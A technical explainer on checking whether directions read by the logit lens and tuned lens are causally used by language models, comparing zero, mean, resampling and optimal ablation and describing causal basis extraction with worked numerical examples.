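# Causal ablation tests of directions found with the logit lens and the tuned lens

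## What the lenses read and why a readout needs a causal test

The logit lens and the tuned lens each take the vector of numbers at an intermediate layer of a language model and turn it into a ranking of possible next words. Researchers use these rankings to follow how a prediction forms, to look for intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, and to flag unusual inputs. A ranking shows what an observer can decode from the vector, but not whether the model relies on the same information. To test this with causal ablation, researchers remove the part of the vector that the lens depends on, run the rest of the model, and check whether the model's output changes in the same way as the lens's output.

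### The residual stream and the output

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The vector's value after a given layer is called the hidden state at that layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) explains that the residual stream at the first layer encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a fixed unembedding matrix, W_U, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

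Comparing a lens with a model means comparing two such probability distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here v runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and it grows when q assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under p. With a base-2 logarithm, the divergence is measured in bits.

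### The two lenses

Each layer adds an update F to the hidden state h that it receives, so the hidden state after a layer is h + F(h). Adding up all the updates still to come after layer ℓ gives the model's output logits as a function of the hidden state there:

$$\text{output}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\text{later layers}} F\Big]\, W_U$$

The logit lens sets the sum of later updates to zero:

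$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{LayerNorm}[h]\, W_U$$

The logit lens needs no training and works reasonably well on GPT-2, the model it was introduced on in 2020. But it assumes that a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction that the unembedding matrix W_U reads. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that a layer may store a concept along any direction that suits the later computation, and that only the last layers have to line up with W_U.

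The assumption failed on several model families. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of EleutherAI's GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the multilingual model BLOOM and Meta's OPT-125M, the lens's top-ranked token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

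They also measured bias by averaging the probability that each vocabulary item received over a whole dataset, once for the lens and once for the model's final output, and taking the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even in a version that keeps the model's last layer in the readout. For comparison, the same measure between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits. The logit lens therefore systematically favoured some words whatever the text, so a reader who treats its layer-by-layer output as a developing belief will misread it.

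The tuned lens makes two corrections. Zero is an arbitrary stand-in for the missing updates, since later layers may add something far from zero on average, so Belrose and colleagues put a learned constant b in its place. They also found that the covariance of hidden states drifts as layers get further apart, which suggests that different layers represent the same features differently. A learned matrix A therefore maps the hidden state from the layer's own coordinates to those of the final layer:

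$$\text{TunedLens}(h) = \text{LogitLens}(Ah + b)$$

Each layer has its own translator, the pair (A, b). Training keeps the model and its unembedding matrix fixed and adjusts the translator to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final output distribution to the lens's distribution.

In the 2023 experiments, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and lower perplexity across the model families tested, which ran up to 20 billion parameters. (Perplexity measures how much probability a distribution gives to the tokens that actually follow; lower is better.) The tuned lens also has higher predictive fidelity, meaning that its readout matches the model's final output more closely, largely because it is trained to match that output.

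The tuned lens does not improve on the logit lens in every use. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the positions where vision-language models hold pieces of an image, and counted how many readouts made sense. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one pairing of language model and image encoder and did worse on the other three. In an exploratory check with a single random seed, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped one lens for the other and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. The tuned lens remains in use. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trained tuned lenses for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, using much the same recipe as in 2023.

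### Why a good prediction is not evidence of use

The training objective rewards a translator for using anything in the hidden state that helps predict the final output, whether or not later layers use it. A probe trained on correct answers may learn facts that the model never learned. Training on the model's own output protects against this, but the translator can still rely on features that correlate with the output without affecting it.

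In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", a middle-layer hidden state at the last position may carry a cue that the text is about French sights but not yet carry the word "Paris". Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, often brings facts about a subject to the last token only at specific layers. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a tool for reading and editing hidden states, observes this directly. Even if no later layer reads the topic cue and the model gets "Paris" entirely from the position of "Tower", the cue and the output "Paris" still often occur together in the translator's training data, so training gives the cue some weight.

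A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose the model outputs "Paris" 1% of the time in general and 40% of the time when the cue is present. On a prompt where the model is practically certain of "Paris", the KL loss is about −log₂ of the probability that the lens gives to that word. The loss is 6.6 bits for a lens that doesn't use the cue and 1.3 bits for one that does. If the cue is then erased from the hidden state, "Paris" drops in the second lens's ranking, but the model still answers "Paris".

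Let v be the direction of the cue. The model does not use v if adding any multiple of v to the hidden state leaves the final output the same. This can happen when the unembedding matrix W_U gives v almost no weight and no later layer uses it. The logit lens would then fail to detect v as well. The tuned lens might still detect it, because the translator's matrix A, which can correct for drifting coordinates, can also rotate v into a direction that W_U does score.

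Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in a large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when they compared lenses on prompts with a known intermediate step. On one prompt, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red", but the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, crowding out the intermediate step. They attribute this to the tuned lens inferring from early signals what kind of token the answer will be, then reporting the most likely token of that kind. They also found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b alone. Because b is the same for every input, the better predictive fidelity at those layers did not come from what the model was computing about the text.

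The logit lens has no translator to train, so it cannot pick up shortcuts in this way, but a component that it reads at layer 10 may still be left over from earlier processing, or later layers may overwrite it before the output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes both lenses as correlational: a decoded token shows at most that someone could recover that information from the hidden state.

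A lens can decode a better prediction than the model's final output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes whose true next-token probabilities the experimenters know. Tuned-lens readouts from intermediate layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was. Evidently, some of the information the lens could read in those layers did not reach the output.

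### Decodable information in intervention experiments

The same gap appears with probes, which are small classifiers trained to extract a property from hidden states. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) decoded the correct belief about a hidden Markov process from the hidden states of OLMo-2-1B with high accuracy, but interventions on that belief failed entirely, even when they replaced the full hidden state. In speech models, *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) replaced decodable emotion information outside the space the model's own readout depends on. The rate of changed answers rose by no more than about two percentage points in any condition.

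Sometimes the decoded information does affect the output. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied audio models whose late layers encode tone of voice more clearly than their answers reflect it. Pushing the hidden state along the decoded direction systematically shifted the answer probabilities, and so did swapping in natural hidden states from clips of the opposite class. The models were using the signal, but too weakly. Showing this took an intervention, because the readout would look the same if later layers did not use the signal at all.

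A third outcome is that ablation has the opposite of the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a 160-million-parameter model that did worse than chance at choosing between names. A single direction in the hidden state encoded whether a name had already appeared, and it seemed a likely cause of the errors. Removing the direction once lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230. Accuracy should have risen if the direction was causing the errors, so the direction affected the output, but not in the way its label suggested.

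Null results can also mislead. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged behaviour after an erasure does not prove the information was unused, since a model may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another route. The intervention may also not work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first tried its steering method at the position where the model gives its answer, as a check the method had to pass. The method changed none of 400 answers, so the paper treats the steering experiment as uninterpretable.

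### What a lens has to satisfy

Belrose and colleagues proposed two requirements to address the worry about correlated features. The first is that if changing the hidden state along some direction alters the lens's output a lot, it should also alter the model's output a lot. The topic cue in the Eiffel Tower example fails this requirement.

The second requirement is that these directions should affect the lens and the model in the same way. If an intervention doubles the probability of "dog" in the lens, the model's probability of "dog" should rise similarly. A direction could meet the first requirement but fail this one. For example, removing it might lower the probability of "Paris" in the lens but make the model switch to writing in French. The two effects might be equally large, but the lens would not show what the direction does in the model.

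A lens that meets both requirements has causal fidelity, which means that interventions on the directions it uses affect the model as they affect the lens. A lens can meet both and still ignore directions that the model depends on heavily, so causal fidelity does not guarantee that a readout is complete.

A test of the two requirements goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose a model, a layer and a sample of text, run the model, and store the hidden states at that layer.
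2. Choose a way to remove a direction, which means choosing the value to put in its place.
3. Find the lens directions, either with a search such as causal basis extraction or by taking the direction that raises one particular token's score.
4. Ablate each direction, pass the altered hidden state both to the lens and to the remaining layers of the model, and compare the sizes of the two changes.
5. Compare the content of the changes, to see whether the same tokens rise and fall in both outputs.
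6. Repeat the procedure for competing lenses, which since 2026 include the Jacobian lens, built from average derivatives of late hidden states with respect to earlier ones.
7. Check whether later layers made up for the ablation, and whether removing an arbitrary direction would have had the same effect.

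## How to remove a direction from a hidden state

A hidden state has a coordinate along every direction, so an ablation can only replace the coordinate along the chosen direction with another number. The choice of number affects the result, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

### Four replacement values

Let u be a direction of length one. The coordinate of a hidden state h along u is the inner product c = ⟨h, u⟩. Ablation changes c to a new value a and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

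$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (a - c)\,u$$

Zero ablation sets a to 0. Mean ablation sets a to μ, the average of c over a dataset. Resampling ablation sets a to c′, the coordinate of the hidden state h′ that the model produces on another, randomly chosen input. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), sets a to a*, the constant that changes the model's output least on average.

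To remove several directions at once, let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto their span, and let h̄ be the mean hidden state. The same four methods become:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:} \quad & h - Ph \\
\text{mean:} \quad & h + P(\bar h - h) \\
\text{resampling:} \quad & h + P(h' - h) \\
\text{optimal:} \quad & h - Ph + a^*, \text{ with } a^* \text{ in the span}
\end{aligned}$$

In this example, the hidden state has two coordinates, h = (3, 4), and the direction is u = (1, 0). The mean coordinate along u is 2.8, and the other input's coordinate along u is 2.5. Ablation changes the hidden state's coordinate along u from a to c, so the squared distance it moves the state, called the squared displacement, is (a − c)².

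| Method | Altered hidden state | Squared displacement here | Expected squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 4) | 9 | μ² + σ² |
| Mean | (2.8, 4) | 0.04 | σ² |
| Resampling | (2.5, 4) | 0.25 | 2σ² |
| Optimal | (a*, 4) | (a* − 3)² | σ² + (a* − μ)² |

The last column gives averages over inputs, where σ² is the variance of c. For zero ablation the average is E[c²], which equals μ² + σ². For mean ablation it is E[(μ − c)²], which is σ² by definition. For resampling, c′ and c are independent and have the same mean, so E[(c′ − c)²] is the sum of their variances, 2σ². If σ is 0.3 in the example, the three values are 7.93, 0.09 and 0.18.

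Replacing a coordinate with its mean moves hidden states the least on average of any constant, but the resulting hidden states can still be unnatural. Mean ablation gives every input the same coordinate, while resampling keeps the coordinate's usual spread. The difference matters more when ablating a subspace, because the mean may be a combination of coordinates that no text produces. A resampled combination comes from a real input, although it may not fit the rest of the hidden state.

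### Directions that act as a constant

The extra μ² under zero ablation can mislead when a coordinate is large but barely varies. Suppose c stays between 2.5 and 3.1 whatever the text, and later layers rely on it as a constant. The coordinate carries almost no information about the input, but zero ablation still shifts it by about 2.8, which may ruin the output and make the direction look important. Mean ablation shifts it by at most 0.3. Belrose and colleagues chose mean ablation for their search for lens directions because a lens can also rely on such a constant.

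Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured an extreme case in LLaMA2-7B. Up to four coordinates per text were thousands of times larger than the median, and they occurred at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141, so the expected squared displacement from setting it to zero is about 330 times that from setting it to its mean.

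Setting these few values to zero at one layer raised the model's perplexity on WikiText from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values didn't hurt performance, so zeroing alone didn't cause the damage.

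Not every model depends on its massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider set of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Zeroing raised WikiText perplexity from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B. Replacing the activations with their mean was nearly harmless in all three. They found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would damage. These experiments altered single coordinates at a few tokens rather than lens directions, but zeroing a lens direction with a large, steady coordinate would give the same misleading result.

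The choice of ablation method makes little difference in some settings. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) compared methods on ViT, an image model, and RoBERTa, which fills in masked words. In ViT, zero and mean ablation were statistically indistinguishable, and resampling did slightly worse. In RoBERTa, zero and mean ablation gave similar results until about three quarters of the neurons were removed. This would happen if the neurons' average activations were small compared with their spread.

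In other ablation tests, the choice of replacement values can change which method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested methods that score how much each internal component contributes to an output. Some gradient-based methods did well when the test substituted values from another input, but much less well when it substituted zeros.

Zero ablation is still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments, but describes zero as arbitrary and repeats the experiments with mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) prefers it to mean ablation for attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, because the mean-ablation variants it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper treats a large effect as evidence only that the model depends on the head's whole output, including the constant part.

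Mean and resampling ablation depend on the reference dataset. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both remove information that varies across the dataset and keep information that is constant. For example, if every text is in English, mean ablation of a direction that encodes the language keeps its value for English. The direction will look unused even if the model depends on it to choose English words.

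### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

An ablation can change the output by deleting information that the later layers use or by inserting a misleading value. Li and Janson call the second effect spoofing. The inserted value may make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the hidden state, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

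They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and uses one component to distinguish them. If the component's information disappears, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5. Its original prediction gave the correct label a probability of 1, so the KL divergence is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite. Both interventions destroy the same information, so the difference in divergence comes entirely from the inserted value.

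Mean ablation can also distort a model's computation. Suppose a coordinate is always near −1 or +1, and a later layer reacts strongly to values near 0 because they never occur in ordinary text. If the mean is 0, mean ablation triggers that reaction on every input. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the output depends linearly on the ablated value and the loss is squared error, but it can be arbitrarily bad in a nonlinear model.

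Optimal ablation searches for the constant that misleads the model least. Write M(X) for the model's output on a random input X, and M(X; a) for its output when the coordinate is a. The expected loss for a constant a is:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[D_{KL}(M(X)\,\|\,M(X;a))\big]$$

By definition, a* is the value that minimises g. Li and Janson prove that no replacement independent of the input has a lower expected loss. Suppose an experimenter draws the replacement A at random, without regard to X. For each possible value a of A, the inputs still follow their usual distribution, so the expected loss given that value is g(a). The overall loss is the average of g(A) over the draws, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

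$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge g(a^*)$$

Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which the replacement value A is constant. In resampling, A is the coordinate from an independent input. The proof requires A to be independent of X, because a replacement that depends on X could restore the original coordinate and cause no loss.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". They ablated 156 components one at a time. The components were attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately), not lens directions. For the median component, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of the gap under resampling and 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation. Since the optimal constant carries no more information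 about the input than the other replacements do, about two thirds of the median component's apparent importance under mean ablation came from the inserted value.

The ranking of components also changed with the ablation method. Li and Janson's reference was an ablation that takes values from a nearly identical prompt with different names, so that they conflict less with the rest of the hidden state. Optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with this reference, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.590 for zero ablation. A researcher who uses zero ablation may therefore pick the wrong components, as well as overstate how much each one matters.

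Optimal ablation has its own weaknesses. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent starting from the mean, so the result is an estimate of a*. If a component always carries exact information about the input, there may be no neutral value to find. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the optimised constants may activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task, which would make the ablated part look less important than it is.

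### Positions, layers and subspaces

The experimenter also has to decide which positions to ablate. In the Eiffel Tower example, removing a cue at the last position leaves any copy at "Tower" intact, and later attention layers can move that copy to the last position. Removing the cue at every position prevents this. But a lens reads one position at a time, so ablation at every position can affect the model through positions the lens isn't reading. Belrose and colleagues ablated all positions together when they measured how much the model depends on each direction. When they compared the content of the changes, they resampled a subspace at one position at a time.

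Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position from 20,000 samples. Because prompts varied in length, the mean at the last position of the longest prompt could come from that prompt alone and reveal which one it was. They therefore pooled the later positions. For most methods, they left the padding token at the start unchanged, since it is the same for every input and has no information to remove.

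A later layer can also write a removed direction back into the residual stream. To prevent this, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction found at layer 40 and projected it out at all 80 layers. The behaviour under study fell from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed its direction at three points within every layer. This also changed the model's first answers, which came before the part of the conversation being studied, so the paper compared only questions that the model got right both with and without the ablation.

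A lens test is meant to check whether the model uses what the lens reads at a given layer, so ablating the direction only at that layer is a more direct test than ablating it at every layer. Hidden states drift between layers, and the same vector may encode something else 20 layers later. Ablation at every layer would remove that too, which could be why the output changes.

Ablating one direction at a time can miss directions with overlapping roles. If two directions each carry enough information for the answer, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, but removing their span does. The effect of removing a subspace therefore can't be found by adding up the effects of removing single directions. Removing a larger subspace also moves the hidden state further, which may partly explain a larger effect.

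### Outlier dimensions and vector length

Some hidden states have a few dimensions with far higher variance than the rest. Belrose and colleagues found two in Pythia 12B, which appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance of the hidden states from that layer on. They cite earlier work in which ablating an outlier direction drastically harmed performance. Mean ablation displaces the hidden state by an expected squared distance of σ², the variance along the ablated direction, so a large constant coordinate doesn't cause a large displacement but a large variance still does.

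An outlier dimension can strongly affect the ablation of a direction that is nearly orthogonal to it. Suppose the dimensions are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, except for one outlier with a variance of 10,000. The variance along a direction with a cosine of 0.05 to the outlier is then about 0.05² × 10,000 + 1, or 26. The outlier contributes 25 of that, so nearly all of the displacement comes from it. Researchers can check for this by removing the outlier component from the direction and repeating the ablation.

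Outlier dimensions differ from massive activations. Sun and colleagues define an outlier feature as a dimension with large values across many tokens, while a massive activation is a single value at one of a few tokens. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these dimensions held massive activations.

Massive activations cause a different problem for mean ablation. If a coordinate is about 2,557 at the first of 2,048 tokens and near zero elsewhere, its average over all positions is about 1.2, so setting the first token's coordinate to that average is nearly the same as zero ablation. Owen and colleagues avoided this by computing separate means for starting and non-starting tokens.

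Ablation also changes the length of the vector, and each layer normalises its input before using it. In the example above, h = (3, 4) has length 5, and zero ablation reduces the length to 4. If normalisation divides by length, the untouched second coordinate rises 25%, from 0.8 to 1.0. It rises only to 0.82 with mean ablation and 0.85 with resampling. Part of a measured effect may therefore come from rescaling the rest of the hidden state, and this rescaling can also offset an ablation.

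### Information left in correlated directions

Replacing a coordinate with a constant removes the information in that coordinate, but the rest of the hidden state may still contain it. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from other neurons in the same layer. Coordinates along different directions can also be correlated. If c has a correlation of 0.9 with another coordinate, a linear prediction from that coordinate can still recover 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the original values of c after the ablation.

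Even when two directions are orthogonal, their coordinates can rise and fall together from one text to the next. A topic cue may be present along both, and a later layer can read it from either, so ablating one may change nothing.

Correlation can also exaggerate an effect. Resampling only one of two correlated coordinates may leave the hidden state with evidence for French sights along one direction and for tax law along the other. The measured effect can then include the result of this conflict as well as the loss of information. Resampling both coordinates together, from the same other input, removes that particular conflict.

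### Choosing a method

Mean ablation is suited to testing whether the model uses what varies along a direction from one text to the next. It takes little compute and leaves constant contributions in place. Resampling is suited to comparing what changes in the lens with what changes in the model, because each replacement comes from a real input and can push the prediction towards something specific. Zero ablation is appropriate when testing whether the model can do without the whole coordinate, including its constant part, or when the coordinate's average is close to zero.

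Optimal ablation is a good way to measure how much the model must lose without a direction. It is less suited to comparing a lens with a model, because the best constant for one may not be the best for the other. A constant tuned to the model keeps the model's response small but doesn't limit the lens's response, so the lens could look less faithful than it is. Li and Janson used mean ablation when they tested the causal fidelity of a lens they had built with optimal ablation.

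Running more than one ablation method helps locate the source of an effect. If an effect appears under zero ablation but vanishes under mean ablation, the model was probably relying on a constant. If the effect is large under resampling but small under the optimal constant, most of it came from the inserted values.

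## Finding the directions a lens relies on and ablating them in the model

After choosing a replacement value, a researcher needs to find the directions that the lens depends on. A hidden state in Pythia 410M, a small open model from EleutherAI, has 1,024 coordinates, and a lens can depend on directions that combine many of them. Checking one coordinate at a time would miss those combinations, so Belrose and colleagues search for them with an algorithm they call causal basis extraction.

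### Causal basis extraction

The search needs a number for how much a lens depends on a direction. Let f be a function that turns hidden states into token probabilities, such as a lens, and let r(h, v) be the hidden state h after mean ablation along a unit vector v. The influence of v on f is the expected KL divergence between f's outputs before and after the ablation:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v)))\big]$$

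A direction has zero influence if ablating it never changes the output. Because influence is an average, it can't distinguish rare effects from weak ones. If ablating a direction changes one output in a hundred by 2 bits, its influence is 0.02 bits, the same as if ablating it changed every output by 0.02 bits.

The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Collect a batch of hidden states at the chosen layer and compute their mean.
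2. Search all vectors of length one for the vector v₁ with the greatest influence on the lens.
3. Search again among the vectors orthogonal to v₁ to get v₂, then among those orthogonal to both, and so on.
4. After the last search, sort the directions from most to least influential.

In symbols, each search solves:

$$v_i = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sigma(v; f) \quad \text{subject to } \langle v, v_j\rangle = 0 \text{ for all } j < i$$

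Belrose and colleagues started from amnesic probing, an earlier method that looks for the direction whose erasure most reduces a model's accuracy. Because amnesic probing gives only one direction, they adapted an idea from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Their method, causal basis extraction, also finds directions one after another, but ranks them by influence instead of variance.

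The orthogonality rule stops the search from returning the same direction twice, but also limits what later searches can find. Suppose a lens uses one direction for French subjects and another, 60 degrees away, for cities. If v₁ is the French direction, v₂ can contain only the part of the city direction that is perpendicular to v₁. A basis vector therefore may not match any single concept.

Belrose and colleagues computed influence on a single batch of 131,072 tokens, sampled at random from the validation set of the Pile, a large collection of English text. They optimised each vector with L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients, and used a strong Wolfe line search to choose the size of each step. L-BFGS works best when the same vector always gets the same score, which a fixed batch guarantees.

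Each search started from a singular vector of the lens's linear map, which made it converge faster than a random start. The singular vectors of a matrix are the input directions that it stretches most, second most and so on. They are a sensible first guess, but they don't account for how much the hidden states vary along each direction.

With a perfect optimiser, influence could never rise from one search to the next, because every vector available in the later search was also available in the earlier one. In practice, Belrose and colleagues did see influence rise, because the objective is non-convex and the optimiser can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. They therefore sorted the directions at the end.

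Sorting corrects the order but doesn't recover a direction that the search missed. If the first search stops 30 degrees away from the best direction, no later search can return that direction, because it isn't orthogonal to v₁. It will instead be split between v₁ and later vectors.

The algorithm takes a lot of compute because a complete basis requires one search for each dimension of the hidden state. Pythia 410M has 24 layers, so complete bases for all of them require 24,576 searches. Each time the optimiser tries a vector, the lens computes scores for about 50,000 vocabulary items at 131,072 positions, or roughly 6.6 billion scores. Training the lenses takes much less compute. Belrose and colleagues trained a full set for a model in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. They suggest that future versions of the algorithm could optimise a whole subspace at each step instead of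 a single direction.

### What gives a direction its influence

A rough approximation, which is not part of the published method, shows which directions the search tends to select. It holds only when an ablation changes the lens's output by a small amount.

Suppose an ablation adds δⱼ to the logit of token j. If p is the old distribution and q the new one, the softmax gives qⱼ = pⱼ exp(δⱼ) / Σᵢ pᵢ exp(δᵢ). Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence, with natural logarithms, gives:

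$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \log \sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j} - \sum_j p_j \delta_j \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_p(\delta)$$

The last step expands the logarithm to second order, and the mean of δ cancels. Var_p(δ) is the variance of the logit shifts across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is correct because a uniform shift doesn't change the softmax output.

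Mean ablation moves the hidden state along v by μ − c, where c is the original coordinate and μ its average. For small moves, the logit shifts are proportional to the distance moved, so δⱼ = (μ − c)gⱼ, where gⱼ is the shift in token j's logit for a step of length one. If the size of the move is unrelated to how sensitive the lens is on that text, averaging over texts gives:

$$\sigma(v; f) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{Var}(c) \times \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(g)\big]$$

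Influence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A direction can have a large influence only if its coordinate varies from text to text and that variation causes the lens to raise some tokens relative to others.

For example, suppose one direction has a coordinate variance of 4 and a logit-shift variance of 0.01, so its influence is ½ × 4 × 0.01, or 0.02 nats. A second direction, to which the lens is more sensitive, has a coordinate variance of 0.25 and a logit-shift variance of 0.36, so its influence is 0.045 nats. The lens depends more on the second direction, although PCA would rank the first one higher because its coordinate variance is 16 times as large.

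The approximation gets less accurate as the changes grow. If two equally likely tokens shift by +0.2 and −0.2 logits, it gives 0.02 nats, almost exactly the true divergence. If they shift by +2 and −2, it gives 2 nats, which is too high, since the true value is 1.33. The approximation can also be too low. If a token with a probability of 1% gains 5 logits and no other logits change, it gives 0.12 nats, while the true value is 0.86.

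### Directions that mix two sources

The formula also shows a weakness in searching for the direction with the greatest influence. Suppose the two directions in the example are orthogonal, their coordinates are independent, and their logit shifts are uncorrelated across tokens. A direction halfway between them then has the average of their variances, which is 2.125 for the coordinate and 0.185 for the logit shift. Its influence is therefore about 0.197 nats, more than four times that of the sensitive direction.

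Ablating both original directions together removes everything that the halfway direction could carry but changes the lens by only 0.02 + 0.045 = 0.065 nats, so the extra effect of ablating the halfway direction can't come from lost information. The coordinate along the halfway direction depends mostly on the high-variance direction. Replacing that coordinate therefore adds unrelated variation along the sensitive direction, where the lens responds strongly. Li and Janson would count this as spoofing, since the damage comes from what the ablation inserts.

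A search for the greatest influence tends to select such mixtures. The example also has a second halfway direction, at right angles to the first, with the same influence, so an optimiser could settle near either one and two runs might return different vectors. Researchers can check for this problem by ablating the top directions together. If removing their whole span changes the lens's output less than removing one of them alone, the single ablation must have inserted something misleading.

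### A cheaper basis from one matrix decomposition

Li and Janson call the iterative search "expensive and unstable" and replace it with one singular value decomposition (SVD) of AΣ^½, where A is the translator's matrix and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states at the layer. They then multiply the right singular vectors by Σ^½.

To see why this works, we can write a hidden state as its mean plus Σ^½z, where z has variance one in every direction. The translator maps z to AΣ^½z plus a constant. The SVD finds the directions in z that change the translator's output most. Since z varies equally in every direction, the size of the change reflects both the variance of the hidden states and the translator's sensitivity. Multiplying by Σ^½ turns each direction in z into a direction in the hidden state.

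In the earlier example, the two coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Suppose the translator multiplies them by 0.1 and 0.6. The singular values of AΣ^½ are then 0.2 and 0.3, and half their squares are 0.02 and 0.045, which equal the approximate influences. The SVD also returns the two original directions rather than the halfway one, because it separates independent sources of variation in the translator's output.

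The match is exact only because the example treats a change in the translated hidden state as an equal change in the logits. A real lens applies normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U after the translator, and the decomposition ignores both. It can therefore give a high rank to a direction that the translator amplifies but W_U maps to very little change in the logits.

This matters most for the logit lens, which has no translator, so its A is the identity matrix. The same procedure then reduces to PCA and ranks directions by variance alone. At a layer with outlier dimensions, those dimensions would rank first even if they barely affected the lens's output. Including W_U in the matrix before decomposing it would make the ranking better reflect each direction's influence on that output.

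The directions from this method are generally not orthogonal, so ablating one also changes the coordinates along others. The method also requires a linear map to decompose. Li and Janson had a nonlinear lens of their own, so they trained a linear map to approximate it and used the map's weights.

### Ablating the directions in the model

The lens's directions are only candidates until someone ablates them in the model. Belrose and colleagues took a random sample of texts, ran the model up to the chosen layer ℓ, and stored the hidden states. For each direction vᵢ from the search, they ablated vᵢ at every position of a text at once and ran the remaining layers on the altered hidden states. They then measured how far the model's output had moved:

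$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_{>\ell}(r(M_{\le \ell}(x),\,v_i))\big)\Big]$$

Here M_{≤ℓ} is the model up to layer ℓ, and M_{>ℓ} is the rest. The expectation averages over texts and over positions within each text. The quantity is defined like the influence on the lens, except that the model's later layers replace the lens and the ablation covers all positions.

This stage involves no search. The algorithm chose each direction for its effect on the lens, without using the later layers, so a large effect on the model can't be the result of fitting the direction to the model. A scatter plot shows each direction's influence on the lens (horizontal axis) and on the model (vertical axis).

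For the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model. The correlation is 1 when the two influences rank the directions in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. In their plot, no direction had a strong influence on the lens and a weak one on the model.

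Ablating any of the directions changed the model's output at least slightly. Even the weakest had an influence of about 0.002 bits, so the trend line is flat on the left of the plot and rises towards the right. By the small-change approximation, 0.002 bits corresponds to logit shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A shift of that size changes a token's weight relative to the others by about 5%.

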